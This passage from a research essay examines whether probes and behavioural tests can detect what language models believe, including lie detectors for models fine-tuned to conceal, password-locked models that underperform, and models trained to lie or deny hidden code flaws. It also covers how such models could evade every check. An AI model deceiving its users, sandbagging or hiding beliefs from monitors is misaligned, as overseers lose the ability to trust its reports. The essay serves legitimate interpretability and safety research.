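Training the model to conceal wasn't the only cause either. When Cooney used a system prompt to give an ordinary model the gender behaviour, the Apollo probe's accuracy was near chance, so the probe apparently generalizes poorly to this style of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the same prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of its decline. Both probes could also be responding to style. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports that deception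 probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation.

The best detector was another language model that read the written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected the lies by checking that the reasoning revealed them, which favoured a detector that reads it. Written reasoning also doesn't necessarily reflect the computation that produces an answer, especially when the model has trained on examples of such reasoning. Cooney's tests on new tasks only partly address this worry.

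Without such checks, it's unclear whether a model trained to deceive is lying. Cooney surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. For example, a model that does badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password may have learned only to give bad answers when the password is missing. A belief detector may fail on such a model because the model has no concealed belief to detect.

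### When truth and answer are the same label

A probe can also fail because the truth and the model's answer never differed in its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Correct answer in the game |
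|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the secret bit and the correct answer are always the same. Training a probe to predict the bit is therefore the same task as training it to predict the answer, and ally data cannot show which the probe has learned. With rivals, the bit and the answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1.

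Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials. Someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth. But the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer. When Jayabahu trained on both kinds of trial, with the secret bit as the label, the AUROC for the bit rose to 1.000. (This probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the change in labels may not account for the whole improvement.)

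Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained with different versions of the system prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials, their AUROCs for the secret bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

Jayabahu claims only that the truth can be decoded, not that the model believes it. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe performed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

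There is less evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Jayabahu moved the activations along the probe's direction in the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, but at the layers and strengths tried, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

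### What happens without labels

A consistency probe can track either "the secret bit is 1" or "the correct answer is 1", because both reverse truth value when 1 becomes 0. Adding rival trials helps a labelled probe because their labels rule out the game's answer, but a consistency probe doesn't use labels, so the added trials don't rule out that answer.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe in a similar set-up. They fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For Bob, for example, a model would accept 22 + 59 = 91, where the first digit of the sum is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

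They expressed the results as a share of the gap between two AUROCs, 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with labels, on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

Training on Alice's questions alone produced useful probes of both kinds. CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.71, and Mallen and colleagues found that CCS and PCA rarely switched to following the model's output when the prompt changed to Bob. This is a point in favour of methods without labels. But the main attraction of these methods is that they can train on questions nobody can label, and performance fell sharply when they were trained on all the questions, with the AUROC for CCS dropping to about 0.58. One plausible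 reason is that Bob's prompts introduced a second consistent pattern, the answers Bob would give. The full set also contained harder questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

CCS's performance also depended on how the prompts were worded. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format, and none when the formats varied. When the researchers ended each varied prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%. This fits Burns and colleagues' requirement for CCS that the model must be evaluating the truth of its input.

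Mallen and colleagues reasonably took a model's ability to answer correctly for Alice as evidence that it knew the answer. But their target was always the truth, so their experiment can't show whether a probe would recover a false belief. In four of the 12 datasets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is a capital, so a model that replies with Bob's mistaken opinion isn't saying anything false.

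*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A statement's truth was unrelated to its political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, most methods, with or without labels, sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also did worse on mathematics problems when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The experiments did not measure the model's beliefs, but the results support the conclusion of Farquhar and colleagues with more natural data.

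### The regress of validation

To check whether a probe reads a model's beliefs, researchers in all these experiments need another way to find out what the model believes, and the check is only as reliable as that method.

Different methods can give conflicting results for the same model. Cooney's models' answers to direct questions about the user's gender indicate that they have no belief about it, but their translations and written reasoning indicate that they do. For the model trained on inverse-cube gravity, the result depends on whether we ask it to solve a problem or criticize a text. As with Yang and Jia's retractions, the experimenter has to choose which result to count as the model's belief.

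Validating a probe against a model's written reasoning has the same flaw as validating it against truth labels, since a probe that copied the reasoning's mistakes would score higher than one that read the model's beliefs correctly. Cooney similarly notes that some of the lie labels may be wrong, so even a perfect lie detector might score below 100%.

Validating the written reasoning first would require another measure of belief, which would also need validating. Cooney describes a version of this problem. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some existing method can already expose. The tests therefore leave out the lies that no method exposes, which may be the ones we most need a probe to find.

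Combining several imperfect methods can reduce errors. Suppose two methods are each wrong about 10% of a model's beliefs, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of the claims, and only about 1.2% of those shared verdicts will be wrong. This is a good reason to combine repeated answers, behaviour in new tasks and written reasoning, as Cooney and Slocum and colleagues partly do.

But the errors may not be independent. If both methods make the same mistakes, the error stays at 10% even when they agree. All three kinds of evidence are text the model produces, and the same training can shape all of it. A model that had learned to keep a belief out of its answers, work and reasoning would pass all these checks, and researchers would record the opposite belief as the correct reading for the probe.

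## Whether language models have beliefs to read

When a probe fails to recover a model's beliefs, the method may be at fault, or the model may have no beliefs. A better probe would help only in the first case. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) therefore ask separately whether language models have credences and whether our methods would measure them correctly if they did. They conclude that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that the usual measurements could be generally wrong even if they do.

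### Predicting text and tracking truth

The best-known argument against belief in language models starts from how developers train them. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued similarly that a bare language model only captures which words are likely to follow which. He allowed that it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. But it is a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he thought the same of a bare language model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

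1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text.
2. A system rewarded only for predicting text has no internal states that respond to whether claims are true.
3. A system without such states has no beliefs.
4. So language models have no beliefs.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject the second premise because the goal a system is trained on doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. For instance, a model can better predict the last line of a worked sum if it does the sum.

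Goldstein and Levinstein make the same reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and support it with a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Li's team trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The team then used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training games, so it had not simply memorized those games.

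Othello is a favourable case because every list of moves comes from a real board, whereas a model can predict internet text better by also tracking what mistaken authors believe. The experiment therefore undermines the second premise but doesn't show that language models have beliefs about medicine or history. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which an organism does better with inaccurate beliefs, or gains nothing from forming beliefs at all, and they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

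Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the more general idea that a model is "just" predicting tokens or multiplying matrices. This would make beliefs superfluous only if the mechanical explanation competed with the explanation by beliefs and was better. They doubt that the two compete, since most people accept that we can explain the same human action in terms of both neurons and beliefs. They also doubt that the mechanical explanation is better, because it fits any output and so doesn't help us predict which problems a model will solve. An explanation by beliefs is better in this respect only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

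### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but question whether any of those states is defective when false, as a belief is and an act of imagining need not be. Suppose that a model trained only on text learns a picture of the world that is simpler than the truth but predicts the text just as well. The picture does everything that training requires, so its falsehood isn't a defect, and they conclude that it doesn't consist of beliefs. They think that truthfulness training or perception could make truth a standard for the model's states, and that coherence norms would then apply to the model too.

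One can object that a part of a system may have a different job from the one the whole system is rewarded for. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a theory on which a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects because natural selection favoured toads that caught flies. Selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but the state still fails at its job if it fires when no such object is nearby. Similarly, training might favour a state because it tracks whether claims are true, even if the training rewards only prediction. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that training would favour tracking truth only as far as it helps prediction. But selection favoured accuracy about flies only as far as it helped toads survive, so this answer would also cast doubt on whether the toad's states represent such objects.

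Whether language models have beliefs may not matter to someone using a probe. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish training text selected for its truth from text that merely happens to be true, and think that only the first could make truth the standard for a model's states. Suppose two developers train the same network on the same files, in the same order and from the same starting weights, but one chose the files because they were true and the other because they were cheap. The resulting models are identical, but on this account only the first may have beliefs. Every probe would give the same readings for both models, and those readings would predict the same behaviour. A user needs to know if a model recommends a drug that its activations mark as dangerous, whichever developer trained it.

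The standard may still matter to whether we should call the recommendation a lie or criticize the model as irrational. Truthfulness training can also matter to a probe's user because it changes the weights. A model that only predicts text has to represent many people's views and has no obvious need to treat any of them as its own. Rewarding true answers might give one set of representations a special influence on what the model says, which would make that set a better candidate for the model's own view. Researchers could look for that influence without first settling what the representations are supposed to do.

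### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Shanahan and others have also observed that a small change in a question can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. They suggest two possible responses but leave the question open. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so that one plays chess and another writes poetry. Or the model may have constant beliefs and a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different users different things.

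Both responses cause trouble for a probe. If every conversation is a separate believer, a probe trained on thousands of runs combines the activations of thousands of believers, who may disagree. And if we put changes in a model's answers down to lying, we can reconcile almost any set of answers with constant beliefs, unless we have another way to find out what it believes.

An inconsistency in a model's answers is evidence against a stable belief only to the extent that nothing else explains it equally well. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that she had memorized the answers. But a failure can also have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. Language models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word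 as a few chunks instead of as letters.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's behaviour a single degree of belief could predict. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model three questions about how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf, and 13 questions that called for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out.

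They then assumed that each case had a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that for each decision

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

Here a and b depend on the question but not on the case, and b is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if b is 2 and a is the logarithm of 4, a model with z = 0.2 answers "yes" 20% of the time, one with z = 1/3 half the time, and one with z = 0.6 90% of the time. The formula has to be this simple because a flexible enough one could fit any behaviour with a single number.

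Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions for less capable models were much worse.

Models were also given the same decision in three equivalent forms. A model was told to act if the probability was above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Weaker models often needed a higher z to take the bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

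These results are strong evidence against the claim that capable models have no steady view on questions of this kind. But Smolin and Wilder varied the question and not the character the model was playing, and changing the character could matter more. They also inferred z entirely from what the models wrote, so if a model gave the same false impression in all 16 answers, z would reflect that impression. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

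In a further experiment, two models reasoned about each case before giving a probability. Each model wrote five pieces of reasoning per case and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning it had written. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well. The separate-agents response therefore seems partly right. Different runs of a model share much of their outlook but can reach different conclusions from the same facts. A probe applied before the reasoning may also miss the credence that the model acts on afterwards.

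*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. Suppose a model is certain that a claim is true in 70% of runs and certain that it is false in the other 30%. Its average credence is 0.7, but it doesn't have that credence in any run. A perfect probe would read 1 in some runs and 0 in others. If we averaged its readings, we would mistake disagreement between runs for doubt within each one.

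Stability can also vary from claim to claim. Dies and colleagues take a claim that their probe classifies as believed and pair it with every other statement x that the probe doesn't classify as disbelieved. For each pair, they run the probe on "Given x," followed by the claim. The claim's stability is the share of pairs for which the probe's reading stays above a threshold. In the typical model, stability averaged 0.88 for claims about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs.

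When the models were then challenged repeatedly in conversation, the less stable claims shifted more on average than other claims with similar probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The activations therefore partly predicted which answers would change. However, the threshold can be as low as one third, so some claims that count as believed may have only weak support.

### Credence as a ratio of assent to dissent

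Another approach defines credence by the probabilities of a model's replies, so there is no hidden state to find. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and measuring the probability of each possible reply. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.5, other forms of assent, such as "indeed", total 0.1, and "no" and other forms of dissent total 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to replies that do neither, such as a remark that a language model can't discuss the subject.

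The probability of "yes" alone would be too low a measure, because a model can agree in other words. Total assent, 0.6, is also too low, because the evasive replies take up some of the probability. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compare assent with dissent and ignore everything else:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

This works for any claim a model can answer questions about, and it needs neither labels nor a probe.

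Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which express an attitude to the claim, unlike an irrelevant word such as "triangle". If the remaining 0.2 in the example all went to "probably not", the ratio would still be 0.75, but counting those replies as dissent would lower it to 0.6. Counting them as full dissent also seems wrong, since "probably not" is weaker than "no", and there is no obvious way to combine a word's strength with its probability. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies so that they can check whether a model's hedges match its credence.

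Another problem is that a model may give different probabilities for different wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...". Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between them.

The numbers also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the assent goes to "yes" and all the dissent to "no":

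| Temperature | Assent / (assent + dissent) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 |

The user chooses the temperature, so it can't be part of what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest that the natural choice is the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. Researchers can also reduce the problem of wording by combining many questions, as Smolin and Wilder do.

Hofweber and colleagues concede a limitation that is harder to fix, which is that their definition fails for models that have learned to lie. Suppose a model has hidden a flaw in some code, and its activations mark "this code contains a flaw" as true, but it has learned to deny this, giving assent a probability of 0.02 and dissent 0.78. The formula then gives a credence of 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, as if the denial were sincere. Hofweber and colleagues say that they are defining only "revealed belief", and they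 are unsure whether we can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of its text.

But the main reason to use a probe was that a model's answers might be misleading. Although the ratio is a simpler way to estimate an honest model's credence, it gives the wrong number when the model isn't honest.

### No beliefs, or beliefs we cannot identify

If a model can lie, its beliefs are harder to discover, but that is no reason to think it has none. Keeling and Street's objections about wording and temperature likewise show that current methods of measurement may be unreliable, but not that no method could work. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about methods that look inside a model, because researchers have complete access to its activations and still have much to learn about what those activations do.

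The evidence that language models have beliefs is also incomplete. Keeling and Street accept that the success of probes at predicting truth makes it more plausible that models have attitudes to claims, but these attitudes might not be beliefs. If the strength of a model's desires about claims happened to correlate with whether the claims were true, a probe could predict truth from the desires. Even if the attitudes were beliefs, they might not come in degrees, in which case the model would have no credences.

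Writers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something. It points out that a model's sentences could be true or false even if the model had no mental states. This is a reason to withhold judgement, but it does not show that models lack beliefs.

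*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief allow language agents to have beliefs. A language agent is built around a language model and keeps records in ordinary language. If such a record counts as a belief, anyone with access to the record can read the belief. But we learn little from this about the activations of the model inside the agent.

A model could also have beliefs without a separate internal state for each one. Some philosophers hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, however it works inside. Imagine two models that give the same answers to all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions about a patient. One estimates the risk of kidney disease once and uses that estimate for every answer. The other works out each answer by a different route, and the answers happen to agree. On the behavioural view, both models have the same belief, but only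 the first has a single estimate for a probe to read.

Researchers could tell these models apart by changing the state that a probe reads. In the first model, raising the estimate should change the stated probability, the decision to test the patient and the response to a bet, all in the same direction. In the second, changing a state on one route might affect only one answer. A probe could then fail even though the model had the belief, and a better probe would not help.

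## Radical interpretation and the comparison with human minds

If a system's beliefs are whichever ones best explain its behaviour, we need a way to work out what they are. Philosophers have studied this problem in people as radical interpretation, the task of working out what a subject believes, wants and means from evidence that presupposes none of these. Interpreters rely partly on coherence, so a defender of consistency probes might hope to use their arguments.

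### Davidson on charity

In his 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson considers how someone could interpret a language that nobody has translated. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this interpreter as caught in a circle, because she needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what his sentences mean, and she needs to know what they mean to work out what he believes. Davidson gave an example in 1974. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats.) He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches and have made no mistake.

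Davidson breaks the circle by assuming that speakers are mostly right. Suppose Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it otherwise. If the interpreter assumes that Kurt can usually tell whether it is raining, she can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein also rely on this assumption of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, where the interpreter looks for beliefs that fit together logically, and correspondence, where she assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as she would.

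Davidson treats charity as a requirement for interpretation, not just a hunch that people are sensible. He concludes that if an interpreter can't find a largely consistent and true set of beliefs for a creature, we have no reason to think it has beliefs. He argues that a belief gets its content from other beliefs. For example, he questions whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is a large solid body circling a star, it isn't clear that they were thinking about the earth.

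Radical interpretation provides the defence of coherence that the betting and accuracy arguments could not. If a probe's readings are hopelessly incoherent, we have reason to reject the probe or to doubt that the model has beliefs. But on this account coherence is only necessary for belief, not sufficient. Davidson's interpreter also requires coherence across everything she ascribes to a speaker, taking into account his surroundings and the sentences he accepts, whereas a consistency probe requires it only of one set of numbers, taken alone.

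Even the claim that coherence is necessary for belief is open to dispute. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that Davidson starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports. An interpreter may need to assume coherence to make any progress, but that doesn't mean the subject must be coherent to have beliefs.

### Lewis on solving for everything at once

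The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, but nothing about his mind or language. The task is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words together. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's may also use what happens inside Karl's head. This difference matters for probes because they read a model's internal activations.

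We have to infer beliefs and desires together because behaviour depends on both. If Karl sends a tourist the wrong way to the station, he may want to help and be mistaken about the route, or he may know the route and want to mislead. When a language model wrongly reports that some code has no flaws, it could likewise be mistaken or trying to mislead.

Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to use an agent's choices to separate what they believe from what they want, and Davidson took his method as a model. Suppose Karl would rather spend a week in Rome than in Oslo. We can set the value of Rome to 1 and the value of Oslo to 0. One ticket sends him to Rome if a coin lands heads and to Oslo if it lands tails, and another does the reverse. If p is his credence in heads, the tickets are worth p and 1 − p to him. If he is indifferent between them, these values are equal, so p must be 0.5.

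We can now measure his other desires. If he would swap either ticket for a week in Paris, Paris is worth 0.5. If he would swap an even chance of Rome or Paris for a week in Vienna, Vienna is worth 0.75. Finally, suppose he is indifferent between Vienna and a ticket that takes him to Rome if it rains tomorrow and to Oslo if it doesn't. Then his credence in rain is 0.75. We have found a credence from his choices without knowing in advance how much he wanted anything.

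Lewis proposed six principles for the whole problem. The last column of the table shows how one might apply them to a language model.

| Principle | What it requires for Karl | Possible counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | He has the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and training | Its errors are ones its training would lead us to expect |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Its beliefs and goals explain what it says and does |
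| Truthfulness | He normally tries to say what is true in his language | It normally answers honestly |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow simple, uniform rules | The same rules apply to simple and compound sentences |
| Manifestation | The beliefs he could put into words normally show in what he is disposed to say | Its readings normally match its answers |
| Triangle | His beliefs come out the same in his language and in ours | Translating a sentence doesn't change its reading |

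Coherence is mainly part of rationalization, since Lewis understood good reasons in terms of credences and desires that fit together. Like Davidson, he made coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. But a coherent interpretation that broke the other principles would still be bad. For example, if it attributed to Karl the belief that the station was on the moon, he would have no evidence for that belief and nothing he did would make sense.

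Lewis's version of charity also has us ascribe to Karl the errors that we would have made, or should have made, with his evidence and training, rather than assume that he is right. On this principle, the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents about cakes should believe the false baking temperature. A probe that rates the claim as false would then be suspect, however well it tracks the truth. The principle thus lets us predict false beliefs without using the probe. The prediction is less clear for the most absurd implanted claims, because the rest of what the model has read counts heavily against them.

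### Quine's indeterminacy

More than one interpretation may satisfy all the constraints. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because whenever one is present, so is the other. The linguist can't settle the question by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because she can change her translation of "the same" to fit either meaning. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there can "never be one unique, correct way" of determining what people mean and believe.

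This kind of indeterminacy is a minor problem for a probe. "There is a rabbit" and "There is an undetached rabbit part" are true in the same circumstances, so we can rely on a reading of 0.9 without deciding between them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly accepts that many propositions could describe a person's belief, and that there may be no deeper truth about exactly which one they believe.

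Davidson thought that indeterminacy was harmless if the alternatives are different ways of stating the same facts. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because the order and the relative gaps are the same. The choice of scale in Zynda's argument is harmless for the same reason. But the rivals that pass a coherence test do not all state the same facts. According to one, Canberra is the capital of Australia, while according to another it is Sydney, so someone who relied on the wrong one would be misled.

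*Concept Alignment* (2024) uses Quine's argument to warn that an AI system can take part in a conversation without sharing our concepts. If a model applied the word "safe" to every drug that regulators had approved, a probe could correctly read the model's high confidence in "this drug is safe" and still mislead a patient.

### Newman's objection

A claim about structure alone can be nearly empty. Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts and not what the parts or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that any collection with enough members has every such structure. For example, the claim that some relation puts four cups in order from first to last is true of any four cups, because you can list them in any order and let the relation be "comes earlier on this list". You learn from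 it only how many cups there are.

No published source seems to compare Newman's objection with the problem for consistency probes, but the parallel is close. Suppose someone claims that some function of a model's activations gives coherent numbers. For any valuation, even one that makes Sydney the capital of Australia, we can list the activations and give each one the value that the valuation assigns to its sentence. This list defines a function with perfectly coherent outputs, as long as no two sentences with different values have the same activation. The claim therefore implies little more than that the network gives different sentences different activations, which a network with random weights may also do.

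The parallel extends only to the existence of rival functions. A function defined by a list has no values for sentences outside the list, so it can't pass a test on new sentences, though a systematic rival, such as one based on a character's viewpoint, still can.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about algorithms. Researchers often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, so they look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly correspond to a step with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

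Sutter and colleagues show that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". These models had learned nothing, but maps from their activations to an algorithm for this task passed 100% of the replacement tests.

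An obvious way to choose among coherent rival probes is to change an activation and watch the output. Sutter and colleagues show that such experiments can also become trivial if we put no limit on the maps between activations and what they supposedly represent. They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. A simple map that works is therefore better evidence than a complicated one.

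### Natural properties and linear features

One reply to Newman is to count only some relations as real. Lewis proposed something similar for belief in 1983. Suppose Karl has seen many emeralds, all green. Call something grue if it is either green and first seen before 2100, or blue and not first seen before then. All the emeralds he has seen are also grue, so his behaviour so far fits both the belief that all emeralds are green and the belief that all emeralds are grue. Lewis held that green is a more natural property than grue because it marks a real similarity among things. He also held that when interpretations fit equally well, a good interpretation favours beliefs about natural properties.

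Researchers make a comparable choice when they prefer linear probes, which rules out most arbitrary functions of the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider naturalness as a way to exclude contrived maps between networks and algorithms. They doubt that a theory concerned only with controlling a system can justify this restriction, since we can use even a contrived map to work out how to change the system's output. They don't extend the comparison to consistency probes.

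Their own argument for simple maps is based on prediction. They describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, such as whether both pairs match. The steps of the expected algorithm didn't correspond to groups of individual units, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer revealed them. If an algorithm is encoded in a form native to the network, knowing the algorithm should help us predict what the network will do with new shapes, whereas a contrived map may fit every case we have tried and still fail on new ones.

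Linearity is only loosely analogous to Lewis's naturalness, because naturalness ranks the things a belief could be about, whereas linearity ranks the ways a network could store it. A network could store "grue" along a straight line, or "green" along a complicated curve. It could also store a conspiracy theorist's opinions linearly, so a preference for linear probes would not rule them out.

How simple a representation looks also depends on the categories we use to describe it. Kenneth Li's team needed non-linear probes to read the Othello board well from a network's activations when they classified the squares as black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if they classified the occupied squares as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. We may have the same difficulty finding a language model's beliefs if its natural categories also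 differ from the ones we try first.

### The parity reply

So far, the difficulties apply to people as well as machines. Someone who wants to attribute beliefs to language models can use this in a reply:

1. The evidence about a person is compatible with more than one set of beliefs.
2. We nevertheless have good reason to attribute particular beliefs to people.
3. So the fact that evidence leaves several sets of beliefs open is not enough to defeat an attribution.
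4. This holds for machines as much as for people.
5. So underdetermination alone doesn't defeat attributing beliefs to machines.

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* gives an example that supports the first premise. We can't discover what a language model really thinks by prompting it, because everything in the prompt can influence the answer. But psychologists have a similar problem with people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same outcomes in different words. Some economists object that the subjects may have treated the wording as evidence about the outcomes, so their beliefs may have changed with it.

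The argument seems sound, but it only answers a sceptic who thinks that a single rival interpretation is enough to rule out belief. It doesn't show that we have the same reasons for attributing beliefs to a model as to people, and the second premise depends on those reasons.

### How models differ from people as subjects

We can interpret people and animals partly because we have a fair idea of what they want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog near unattended food. We can be fairly sure that the dog wants to eat, so we can infer what it believes about the food from what it does. We are much less sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. Speech and action are also hard to separate in a model that only holds conversations. If a person says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, we take the refusal as better evidence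 of what they believe. We have no obvious reason to prefer either statement when a model says that the bridge is safe and later says that it isn't.

This problem is smaller for models that run as agents, because they can edit files, run programs and make purchases. But Ramsey's method is still hard to apply, because we are unsure of their goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive money for a good forecast, and might not care about money even if it could. We can train a model to pursue a reward, but we then have to show that it wants the reward and hasn't just learned the behaviour that earned it.

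People also share an evolutionary and cultural history, so each of us can use ourselves as a rough guide to others. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had put the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind. A brain state that normally stores a belief in human beings can count as storing one in Karl even if it works badly in him. A fine-tuned model's kind is much less clear. It could be the model before fine-tuning, every model with the same design, or the set of characters that the model can play, and a state's normal role might differ among them.

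Similar answers may also come from very different mechanisms. Quine compared speakers of the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. Levinstein and Herrmann apply this image to language models and conclude that we should be careful about inferring a human-like internal structure from human-like text.

In other respects, models are easier subjects than people. Lewis had to imagine knowing every physical fact about Karl, but we can record every weight and activation in a network. We can change one activation and leave the rest alone. We can also reset a model to the same state and ask it a thousand versions of a question, each with one word changed, whereas Karl would remember the earlier questions and grow tired or suspicious. We can therefore test by experiment many claims about what a model would have said in other circumstances,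 where for Karl we could only guess.

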